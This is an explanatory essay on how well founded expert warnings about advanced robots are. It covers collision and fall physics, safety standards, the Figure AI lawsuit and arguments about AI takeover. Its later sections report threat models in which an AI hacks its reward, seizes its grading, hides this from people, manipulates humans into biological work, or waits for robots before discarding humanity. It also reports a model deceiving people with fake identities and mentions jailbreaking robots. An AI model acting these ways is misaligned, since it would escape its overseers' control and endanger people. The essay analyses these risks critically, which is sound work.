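# Expert warnings about advanced robots: how well founded they are and how the press reports them

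## What the warnings say and who gives them

Experts have long warned that robots can hurt people. The warnings now come from roboticists, computer-security researchers, philosophers of war and employees of AI companies. These experts mostly worry about different things, though newspapers often report their warnings under similar headlines.

On 18 October 2026 the Danish tabloid B.T. published a typical report of such a warning, *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden* (Andersen, 2026). It said that AI bosses had sounded the alarm about humanity and that artificial intelligence might be steering robots within a few years. Andersen asked whether a "Terminator" scenario was close, referring to the 1984 film in which machines wage war on people. The picture showed robots in battle as a former Ukrainian defence minister imagines them some years from now.

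That headline fits four different warnings. A robot under AI control might injure someone nearby by mistake. A criminal might trick or hack it into attacking people. An army might buy it to kill people, which is the danger the picture suggests. Or AI systems might escape human control altogether and use robots as one of their tools, though perhaps not an important one. A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about another, because the harm in an accident is unintended, while in a war the robot's owner intends it.

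Some articles cover all of these warnings. *AI poised at threshold of 'Terminator' moment* (Bhattacharya, 2026), written for the Indian news agency IANS, began with a video from China of a dancing robot that hit a boy across the face. It then moved on to a warning from the AI company Anthropic that AI could start building its own successors, to people who use AI to spread disinformation, and to "killer robots". Bhattacharya conceded that mixing such reports with science fiction may be preposterous. The accident with the dancing robot is not evidence that AI can design AI, and a weapons treaty would not have prevented it.

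### Who gives each warning, and what would support it

Warnings about accidents usually come from roboticists and safety engineers. In *BOT THE BUILDER* (2024), the British tabloid the Daily Star reported researchers' fears that bricklaying and demolition robots could kill their human workmates because the machines cannot reliably detect them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks and policy, lists other causes of accidents: a badly specified goal, a hardware fault, or a failure to understand a situation, as when a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. It also describes the "reality gap", the difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to behave as intended in the real world.

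The natural evidence here is the number of injuries relative to exposure, meaning the number of robots, hours or miles over which the injuries occurred. The video of the boy shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many children have stood near a dancing robot without being hurt.

Misuse is mainly the concern of security researchers. Their standard example is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that an AI model does something its developer trained it to refuse. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercially available machines, including four-legged robots and driving assistants, can be jailbroken like chatbots. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher and co-author of that paper, raises the same worry for general readers in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). Business consultants and journalists give a less specific warning. In the Daily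 Star's *HUMANS ARE EVIL NOT AI* (2023), Kamales Lardi argued that malicious people with AI could do more damage than rogue robots, a claim about AI in general.

A good test of the misuse warning would show how often an attack succeeds on a real robot, what access the attacker needs, and whether the robot can physically carry out the harmful task. Success in the laboratory doesn't show whether criminals would attempt such attacks, given that they have cheaper ways to hurt people. That requires cases from outside the laboratory.

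The armed-robot warning differs from both in that the machine may work perfectly. It usually comes from ethicists, arms-control campaigners and military analysts, including Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Вчені попередили про нову загрозу від роботів*, a paper he co-wrote in *Science Robotics* warns that robots at the front remove psychological barriers to killing, lower the threshold for starting a conflict and make it legally unclear who answers for war crimes. In ZN.UA's opinion column *First It Will Care for Your Mother, Then It Will Kill You*, the columnist insists that the robot "will never rebel", although the title suggests a revolt. The columnist fears a machine that nurses or kills with equal obedience, depending on its software.

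This warning can be checked against contracts, deployments and records of who chose the target, and some evidence already exists. *MARCH OF THE MACHINES* (Campbell, 2026) describes a humanoid called Phantom MK-1, whose maker, the San Francisco company Foundation, has contracts with the US Department of Defense and is running trials in Ukraine. BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* reports that Ukraine's army has landed a robot with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, a contested strip of Russian-occupied land. Neither case establishes the use of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, because a soldier may still be choosing the targets by remote control. Sparrow's claim about the threshold for war is harder to check because it concerns what governments would have done without the robots.

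Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The people who warn of it are mostly AI researchers, and many work for the companies that build the systems. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports that people in the industry believe AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;*, a Greek article based on an analysis by CNN, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of advanced AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%.

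Not every version of this warning involves robots. In the same article Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, puts the turning point at the moment when robots can build the infrastructure for making more robots. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a route without robots, in which an AI manipulates people into carrying out biological experiments for it. Roman Yampolskiy, another AI-safety researcher, warned the Daily Star of a danger that, according to Kurir's *Šta ako AI shvati da mu čovek smeta*, requires neither hatred of humans nor a robot army.

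Headline writers have added robots to warnings about AI. TMZ's *A.I. Expert Warns Robots Are Already Exhibiting Human-Like Behavior* (2026) reported Soares's warning about AI. The Daily Star's *UNPREPAIRED* (2026) carried the line "Rise of the machines in 5yrs" and reported that David Dalrymple, of the British government's scientific research agency, feared the growing capability of AI.

Injury records can't settle the loss-of-control warning, because the event has not happened and might leave no survivors to record it. Its supporters have to argue from indirect evidence, such as experiments on whether models deceive their overseers or resist correction, and measurements of how fast their abilities are growing. Critics dispute the steps from this evidence to a catastrophe. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, objects in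 the Proto Thema article that knowing the theory of a pathogen is very far from making one that works. His objection applies to Larsen's route but not to Soares's self-building factories, which face a different obstacle, the state of robotics.

### What a robot is, and what directs it

In engineering, a robot must have a physical body. A chatbot is a "bot" only by analogy, and that analogy causes much of the confusion in the headlines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, uses definitions from the International Organization for Standardization. An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", which usually means a jointed arm bolted to a factory floor. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work.

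The typical robot is still a robot arm. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that most deployed machines belong to an older generation that does one repetitive job, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Other robots in use include warehouse robots that sort goods and shift pallets, robot vacuum cleaners and mowers, self-driving taxis, and four-legged "robot dogs" that have begun to patrol oil refineries. Most pictures of robots show humanoids, which have a roughly human form, usually with a head, two arms and two legs. But Rachman and colleagues expect much of the AI that enters the physical world in the near term to take less human shapes.

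The way people direct these machines has changed most. Under fixed programming, an engineer specifies the arm's movements in advance and the arm repeats them. A safety engineer can then work out everywhere the arm will go and put a cage or a laser tripwire around that space. Factories have also introduced collaborative applications, where a robot and a person share a space with no cage between them. These already make the safety engineer's job harder.

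A foundation model, a large AI model of the kind behind chatbots, trained on broad data, works from an instruction instead. Barez's example is a request to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The model has to interpret camera images of the room, work out what the person wants, and plan a series of actions that nobody wrote beforehand. In a vision-language-action model, the same network also produces the movements. It turns pictures and words into small units called tokens and predicts which should come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a sentence, except that some of the predicted tokens represent the robot's movements.

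This makes a robot more flexible, but the old safety method no longer works, because engineers can't list every plan in advance when the plan depends on the room and the wording of the request. Attackers also no longer need to touch the hardware, because they can attack the robot through language.

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. Perlo and colleagues describe it as the overlap between classical robots and agentic AI, which is software that pursues goals with some autonomy. They also admit that the term is "partly a marketing technique" to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. The caution is useful because safety research on robots goes back decades and predates the new name.

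### What "more capable" means

A robot's capability includes its strength and speed, its mobility, how well it plans, and how long it can work without a person. These abilities don't advance together, and some companies work mainly on software while others work mainly on hardware, so a robot can be very good in one respect and poor in the rest. For example, a humanoid ran a Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has, but it followed a pre-mapped track with a support crew behind it.

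A stronger or faster robot can injure someone more severely in a collision. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so an arm that moves twice as fast hits with four times the energy. Mobility puts more people at risk, because a walking robot can come near people well beyond the few who would work beside a bolted-down arm.

Better planning could make a model safer or more dangerous. The model might foresee that a glass will slide off the table, but it might also carry out a harmful request more competently. Planning ability (how often a model produces a plan that would achieve the task) is therefore distinct from safety awareness (how often its plan avoids a danger nobody mentioned). Experiments are needed to show whether the two rise together.

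Even a robot that rarely fails will make many mistakes if it works long enough. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. People will catch fewer of these mistakes the longer the robot runs unsupervised.

Each warning depends on different capabilities. Accidents depend heavily on strength and mobility. The loss-of-control warning involves good planning and long unsupervised operation, and in Larsen's version no strength at all. So a statement that robots are "more dangerous because they are more capable" is incomplete unless the speaker names the capability.

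### How many robots there are

The firmest figure is for industrial robots. A September 2026 IFR release, listed with IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), put the number in use worldwide in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new installations. The number in use in 2024 was 4,664,000, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), and China accounted for 54% of that year's installations. Shipments of professional service robots came to almost 250,000 in 2025.

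Humanoids are far fewer and much harder to count. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipments for 2024 and a projection of about 82,000 for 2026, for which they cite the Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market-research firm. Other firms disagree, even about past shipments. For 2025, IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000, compared with the research firm Omdia's count of about 13,000, reported in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of 2026 and a projection of 60,000 for the full year. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* gives more than 22,000 for the same six months.

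The forecasts deserve less trust than the counts. Berg Insight's estimate for the whole of 2026, as reported by I-Connect007, was 16,000, which is lower than either count for the first half alone. Omdia's 2024 *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* also underestimated growth, since annual shipments passed 10,000 in 2025 by Omdia's own count. The 82,000 figure may be too high, but other forecasts in this market have been too low.

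Even on the highest of these numbers, humanoid shipments from 2024 through 2026 would total roughly 100,000, about 2% of the number of industrial robots in use. Few humanoids do ordinary work; IDC found that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Existing injury statistics therefore mainly cover caged or bolted-down arms running fixed programs, while the newest warnings concern machines with little track record so far. However, shows and tours put humanoids among members of the public who have no safety training, and a dancing robot struck the boy in China.

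### An old fear and a present disagreement

People feared robots before any existed. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech term for forced labour, and its artificial workers rise against the humans who made them. General Motors installed the first industrial robot about forty years later. Čapek's plot gave journalists a ready-made story that fits almost any warning about machines. That is a reason to be careful with headlines, but it has no bearing on whether a particular warning is true.

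Opinion today falls into roughly four positions. People who worry about accidents and misuse argue that more capable robots can do more harm, and they want safeguards on the machines themselves. Those who fear loss of control think the robot body is secondary, because an AI that people could not correct would be dangerous with or without one. Opponents of autonomous weapons fear both armed robots and the governments and commanders who use them, so a perfectly obedient machine would not reassure them. Sceptics think the warnings exaggerate what robots can do.

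The experts disagree about whether an AI needs a body to be dangerous, whether to fear a machine that fails or one that does exactly what its owner wants, whether better planning makes a robot safer, and how soon robots will work reliably outside a prepared setting. Injury records and experiments can help answer the last two questions. It is much harder to test in advance whether an AI would need robots to escape human control.

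## The case that more capable robots can do more harm

The argument that abler robots could cause worse accidents does not require a robot to rebel or to want anything. Safety engineers and embodied-AI researchers reason roughly like this:

1. A cage no longer protects people once a robot walks around and plans its own movements.
2. Many of the people it meets, such as patients, children and visitors, have never learned how to behave near it.
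3. So safety has to come from somewhere else.

Barez argues the first point. Aaron Prather supports the second in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, which criticises current standards for overlooking untrained users. The main dispute is over what can replace the cage. Engineers could make the robot too weak or slow to injure anyone, make it stop when something goes wrong, or rely on the AI to avoid danger. All of these tend to get harder as robots become stronger, more mobile and more independent.

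### How hard a robot can hit

The energy of a collision is ½mv², where m is the moving mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. A robot arm with a moving mass of four kilograms carries 0.5 joules at half a metre per second and 8 joules at two metres per second.

How much this hurts depends partly on how far the flesh gives way. If the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness k, it stops an arm of mass m and speed v when the energy it has absorbed, F²/2k, equals the arm's kinetic energy, ½mv². The peak force F is therefore v√(mk). Suppose an engineer wants to keep the force on tissue with a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre below 200 newtons. The four-kilogram arm can then move at up to half a metre per second, but an arm with four times the mass can move at only half that speed. A heavier robot therefore has to work more slowly to stay within the same force limit. These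 numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the person cannot recoil.

Factories already use this approach. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets limits on contact with different parts of the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that these limits are based on the onset of pain and injury, and that engineers must consider pinching as well as impacts.

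There is good evidence that limiting force works. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center drove a lightweight arm with sharp tools into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools cut deep into the soft tissue. With force and speed limiting switched on, the contact forces fell sharply and the researchers saw no injuries. But they concluded that such an arm is safe only with force sensors, limited speed and tools without sharp edges. The last condition is reasonable on an assembly line but hard to meet in a kitchen, where a useful robot would have to pick up knives.

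It is also unclear how well the limits fit the people whom the new robots will meet. Han and colleagues swung aluminium weights at the shoulders and thighs of 37 volunteers, starting at 0.8 metres per second and increasing the speed in steps until the volunteer felt pain or the speed reached 2 metres per second. A wedge-shaped weight typically hurt at a lower force than a rounded one, so a single limit for each body part may not cover robots of different shapes. The volunteers were all aged 19 to 32, and all were men because few women applied. The team excluded anyone with a chronic disease and avoided sensitive or easily injured places such as the neck, hands and pelvis. Such a trial can refine the rules for factories, but it gives little guidance about frail patients or toddlers.

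### Why a walking robot can't simply be switched off

The emergency stop is the simplest protection on a fixed arm. When someone presses a button, the motors lose power and brakes hold the joints in place. The arm can still trap a hand, but it will not move any further.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto that person. To stop safely, it first has to sit, kneel or get into another stable position. That takes working motors, sensors and software, and one of these may have just failed.

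The energy released when a robot falls is its mass times the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) times the height through which its centre of mass drops. A robot that is 0.9 metres tall and weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 44 joules if it falls flat. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, is also twice as wide and twice as deep, so it has eight times the mass, 80 kilograms. Its centre of mass starts twice as high, so its fall releases sixteen times as much energy, about 700 joules.

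A bystander would not absorb all of that, since the floor takes some of it. But the speed is also alarming. If a stiff, uniform body topples like a pole, its top hits the ground at √(3gL), where L is its height. For a height of 1.8 metres, this is about 7 metres per second, more than three times the fastest impact that Han and colleagues allowed in their trial. Force limiting does not help much, because it restrains the motors, and the speed of a fall comes from gravity.

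Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks powerful motors make a humanoid's fall more dangerous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he contrasts stiff humanoids with people, whose springy tendons store energy and release it at the next step. When a humanoid starts to tip, its motors pump energy into its legs to recover its balance. If it recovers, the legs push against the ground and the energy drains away within a fraction of a second. If it falls anyway, the metal legs can accelerate through the air and hit anything in their path.

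Brooks also warns against judging full-size humanoids by the small ones people encounter at shows. By his calculation, a robot twice as large needs eight times as much energy to keep its balance. It may need even more, because a limb's strength grows only with its cross-section, so the bigger robot needs proportionally thicker legs. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. A few years ago he was too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell, and he says he has not dared to go near a walking one since.

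One way to reduce the danger is to build lighter robots, and Brooks acknowledges in a passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026) that many manufacturers are doing so. (He writes there that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, which looks like a slip because his own derivation uses the cube of its length.) Halving a robot's weight without changing its height halves the energy of its fall, although a lighter robot may also lift less. Brooks still predicts, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), that walking humanoids will be too unsafe for close contact with people through 2035 unless someone develops new types of mechanical systems.

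### Mistakes and context

When a robot is strong and hard to stop, it matters more that it chooses the right action, so even small error rates are important. A robot that makes n movements a day and succeeds with probability p will make n(1 − p) mistakes a day on average. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes. To make only one mistake a day, it would have to succeed 99.99% of the time, and to make only one a year, about 99.99997%.

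Most mistakes would be trivial, such as a dropped sock. Suppose only one in 100,000 injures somebody. The robot in the example would then injure someone about once every 1,000 days, and a thousand such robots would do so about once a day. The injury rate is invented, but the calculation shows how total harm can grow even as individual robots become safer. If a manufacturer cuts the error rate to a tenth and then sells twenty times as many robots, the number of mistakes doubles.

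Barez's main argument is that the same movement can be correct in one setting and terrible in another. A robot pouring boiling water from a kettle makes the same motion whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He calls chatbot safety absolute by contrast, because a chatbot should not give anyone a recipe for a bomb. That contrast is a bit too neat, since the right answer to a question about drug doses may also depend on who is asking. But a chatbot's user usually has time to read an answer and reject it, whereas no one can undo the harm once a robot has poured boiling water on someone.

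Barez also doubts that self-driving cars are a good model for regulating household robots. Streets have lanes, signals and traffic laws, so engineers can anticipate much of what a car will encounter. Kitchens and hospital rooms have no equivalent, and he thinks no factory test can predict what a model will do with an object it has never encountered.

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more technical version of this worry. A filter that looks for harmful language does not check whether a movement is physically safe, and an innocent instruction can lead to a dangerous action. They want software to check each planned action against physical constraints, and hardware that can block an unsafe command during execution. People could also misuse robots deliberately, and researchers have already got AI-directed robots to accept harmful requests.

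Barez concludes that a robot's safety should not depend on its AI being right. He proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. This is sound advice for an arm on a stable base, but a walking robot could fall when the brake stops it, so it would also need a controlled way to lower itself to the ground. The zones would need exceptions for some of the most valuable work. Brooks points out that robots caring for elderly people would have to touch them, help them stand and let them lean on the robot.

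### Commercial pressure and the Figure AI lawsuit

Barez expects companies to put fast deployment ahead of careful engineering until regulators decide who is liable for injuries. A former employee of Figure AI, a startup that builds general-purpose humanoids, alleges that the company did something like this.

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that executives dismissed several of his safety concerns because they wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that they fired him days after he raised the risks with them. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel said he warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture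 a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had shown prospective investors, in the same month that it closed a large funding round. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

Figure AI denies all this. According to Futurism, its spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement since then.

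The allegations deserve attention because Gruendel was in a position to know about the tests, but they come from one side of an employment dispute. If the refrigerator story is true, it shows that the robot could strike hard enough to injure someone badly, but not how often it malfunctioned. Test records could settle how hard the robot could strike if the case reaches trial.

### What the rules require

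Regulators and customers often expect companies to follow ISO standards, although the standards are not laws. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition, ISO (2025), replaced the 2011 edition. Its first part covers the robot, and its second part covers how a company installs and uses it.

Hamrikova and colleagues explain that the new edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066, including its approach to contact limits. It describes three ways for people and robots to share a space:

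- The worker guides the robot by hand.
- The robot monitors its speed and its distance from people.
- The robot limits its power and force, so that a collision does not injure anyone.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can count as collaborative, and only after someone has verified and validated it. This is sensible, because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. But it depends on someone knowing in advance what the robot will do. The ISO standard also doesn't cover consumer products or robots in places open to the public.

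ISO 10218 does not cover robots that might fall over, either. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, existing industrial standards did not address machines that must actively keep their balance. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to completion around mid-2028.

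In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft, open to comment from national bodies. ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and plans a second part on how companies should integrate the robots. For household machines it refers manufacturers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, so even a finished ISO 25785-1 would not settle whether a humanoid is safe in someone's home.

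In 2023 the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation, a binding law that replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it, including foreseeable risks from behaviour that changes as the machine learns. Hamrikova and colleagues note that EU law treats a robot not yet integrated into a workplace as partly completed machinery, and that the integrator can carry out the conformity assessment. A family that buys a humanoid has no integrator, so the manufacturer would have to anticipate how people will use it.

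Perlo and colleagues complain that this regulation overlaps confusingly with the EU's AI Act. They also think current rules for robots are ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning. They want mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability. Their proposals would help with the problem of incentives. Testing would be harder to get right because, as Barez points out, an inspector cannot test a robot in every kitchen.

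### Are these ordinary engineering problems?

Many engineers would accept the physics above and still find the warnings overdone. Cars, lifts and power tools can all kill people, and engineers made them acceptably safe through design, testing and rules. The same approach may work for robots. A commenter who appears to work on Digit made this argument in reply to Brooks's essay. Companies can keep a humanoid in a separate work area, as they do with other robots, while standards catch up. The commenter called 24 months a conservative timeline for a robot that could safely work outside that area in an industrial setting.

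The objection also has research behind it. Perlo and colleagues list several methods for constraining a robot's behaviour, drawn from decades of earlier work on robot safety. One is the control barrier function, a mathematical rule that overrides any command that would take the robot outside a safe region.

Suppose h is the distance in metres between the robot's hand and the nearest person, minus a margin of half a metre. The controller might limit the hand's approach speed to 2h metres per second, so the limit is 2 metres per second when the hand is a metre outside the margin and 0.2 when it is ten centimetres outside. If the sensors and motors work properly, the robot's own movement never takes the hand inside the margin, whatever command the AI sends. This is very close to the protected zone that Barez wants.

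The objection is right about a large part of the problem, but it is less reassuring about the robots that companies are promising. Keeping robots apart from people works, but it gives up the main reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in spaces made for people. Brooks asks why anyone would not build a special-purpose machine instead. He responded to the 24-month timeline by saying that all timelines are conservative until they are not. OODA Loop's *2026 and the Rise of Humanoid Robots* notes that robots like Digit often still work apart from their human colleagues.

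The more serious difficulty is that ordinary safety engineering starts from a known task. Hamrikova and colleagues quote ISO's acknowledgement that no standard can list every significant hazard, because hazards depend on the application. They conclude that each new application needs its own systematic analysis. A factory robot that does the same job for years may need only one analysis, but a household robot that accepts spoken instructions may get a new application with each instruction. The control barrier function can keep the robot's hand away from a child if its sensors detect the child, but it only regulates distance, so it doesn't account for hazards such as boiling water in a kettle.

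Preventing falls may prove easier than making sure a robot chooses safe actions. Brooks expects manufacturers to replace the legs of many humanoids with wheels before long, at first two and later perhaps more. A robot on two wheels would still have to balance actively, but one with four wheels on a broad base would stay upright when the power fails. That robot could have an ordinary emergency stop, but it could still pour the water in the wrong place.

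## The case that the threat is uncontrolled AI, with or without robots

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto on 9 November 2026. The published text, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), starts with what he calls his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A force limit or an emergency stop protects people from the robot in front of them, but neither would help much against a takeover.

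Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. He later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but even if they didn't, people would no longer govern themselves.

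That definition does not mention robots. In *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), Spider's Web told Polish readers that the scenario does not require a humanoid with a rifle or a machine that wakes up hating people.

### How an AI could oppose people without hating them

The argument begins with how companies make AI. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares says that developers grow these systems rather than build them. An automatic process adjusts roughly a trillion numbers until the system performs well. If the system later threatens somebody, nobody can find a faulty line of code to fix.

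Much of this training rewards a model for high scores, which it can earn by doing the task or by fooling whatever marks its work. Researchers call the second method reward hacking. Developers can penalise the cheating they notice, but according to Christiano, models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) explains how this could lead to a takeover. If a task is hard enough, the best way for an AI to get a high score is to seize control of the grading. People would object and take back control, so the AI has a reason to hide what it has done or make it irreversible. Almost any goal gives the AI the same reason to keep people from interfering, even if it doesn't dislike anyone.

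Roman Yampolskiy emphasizes AI's indifference to people more. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he imagines an AI that freezes the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, killing everyone as a side effect. He admits that such examples are "not grounded in anything". They illustrate the idea but are not evidence that any AI would do this.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, makes the same point in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* by noting that people can flood an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. The institute criticizes articles that show an armed robot under a headline about Stephen Hawking's fears. It says these combine as many as three misconceptions: that AI must be conscious, that it must be evil, or that it must control robots to be dangerous. A heat-seeking missile pursues a goal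 and is dangerous without being conscious. A superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need "merely an internet connection" to cause trouble, and it could pay or manipulate people to do physical work for it.

The list is undated and partly obsolete. It says most people who worry about superhuman AI expect it to be decades away, but Christiano plainly does not. The list is right that the argument doesn't depend on AI having a robot body, but robots are still relevant. Christiano's second lecture included drones and robots among the advantages an AI might have over people, along with hacking, persuasion and new weapons.

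### How sure Yampolskiy, Hinton and Christiano are

Yampolskiy is the most certain of the three. He compares permanently controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to building a perpetual motion machine, because the safety system would have to avoid every mistake.

Yampolskiy's argument is partly arithmetic. If the chance of a fatal mistake stays at p each year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. But if safety improves so that the risk halves every year, starting from the same 1%, the chance of never suffering a fatal mistake is about 98%. So Yampolskiy needs to show that the risk cannot fall quickly enough, which doesn't follow from the need for perfection alone.

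He also declines to say how a superintelligence would win. Squirrels could not predict guns or traps, he says, and a weak chess player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. The chess analogy is fair up to a point, but chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people currently have the advantage of owning the power stations, the factories and the off switches. Even a grandmaster can lose to a much weaker player after giving up enough pieces.

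Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is less definite. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as doubting that people can keep control by "just outthinking" AI systems, and gives his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* gives his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. In Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he calls a 10% chance of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". These figures cover different outcomes and periods, and Hinton says such numbers are "all just gut feelings". He sees one possible solution in giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for people.

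Christiano's estimate depends on what companies do. If they built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect something like a coin flip. He hopes for much better odds because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he thinks the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses. In September, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1% (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). The later figure may be a real increase or a looser statement of a similar view. Christiano says no model or set of past cases supports any particular number.

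He considers the threat urgent because AI is improving so quickly. Infobae reports that he cited a test of AI on freelance jobs of about ten hours, in which the share of acceptable results rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He now thinks, with low confidence, that there is about a two-in-three chance that AI will speed up its own development in a sustained way. According to Semafor, he long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind is therefore more informative than another warning from Yampolskiy, who would reach the same conclusion at almost any rate of progress.

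### What an AI could do without robots

Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* gives an unusually clear version of the argument that an AI needs no robots, and acknowledges the argument's weak points. In its scenario, an AI designs a biological weapon and gets someone else to make it. The AI might order DNA from a company, win over a disturbed graduate student, or gain access to an automated laboratory, perhaps because people wanted it to cure cancer.

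Some of these steps already have small precedents. Egan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that an Anthropic model, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. This makes it more plausible that an AI could recruit a helper who doesn't know whom he is working for. It is much weaker evidence that the AI could design a pathogen that works, and Eric Xing's objection about the gap between theory and a working pathogen still applies.

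An automated laboratory might shorten that distance by letting an AI run experiments and learn from the failures. But the laboratory is itself made up of robots, though not the kind newspapers picture in stories about an uprising. So this route doesn't need humanoids or robot armies, but it may still need robots.

Other routes need only computers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects more powerful AI to make cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns worse. These could do enormous damage to societies that run hospitals, banks and power grids on software. Killing everyone or ruling them permanently would take more than that, and the lack of robots starts to matter at that point.

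### Why an AI might wait for robots

An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them. Astral Codex Ten points out that if an AI killed everyone tomorrow, the power stations would stop and the AI would "die" too. An AI that cared about its own future would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, at least for now.

Capable robots would remove that reason. In the blog's main scenario, the AI behaves well and waits. Companies and armies adopt it because it is useful, robots build more robots, and eventually machines run the mines, trucks and chip factories. The AI could then do without people. Soares's self-building factories would have the same effect, and Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, asks why anyone would still involve people in physical production once robotics is solved.

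The world has about 5 million industrial robots and roughly 3.6 billion workers, or about 700 workers for each robot. If the number of robots kept growing at the latest rate of 9% a year, it would take about 76 years to match the number of workers. If it doubled every year, it would take between nine and ten years. The comparison is crude, since a welding arm can't replace a nurse and a good robot might replace several people. But it shows how heavily the scenario relies on robots making robots fast enough to raise growth far above today's rate.

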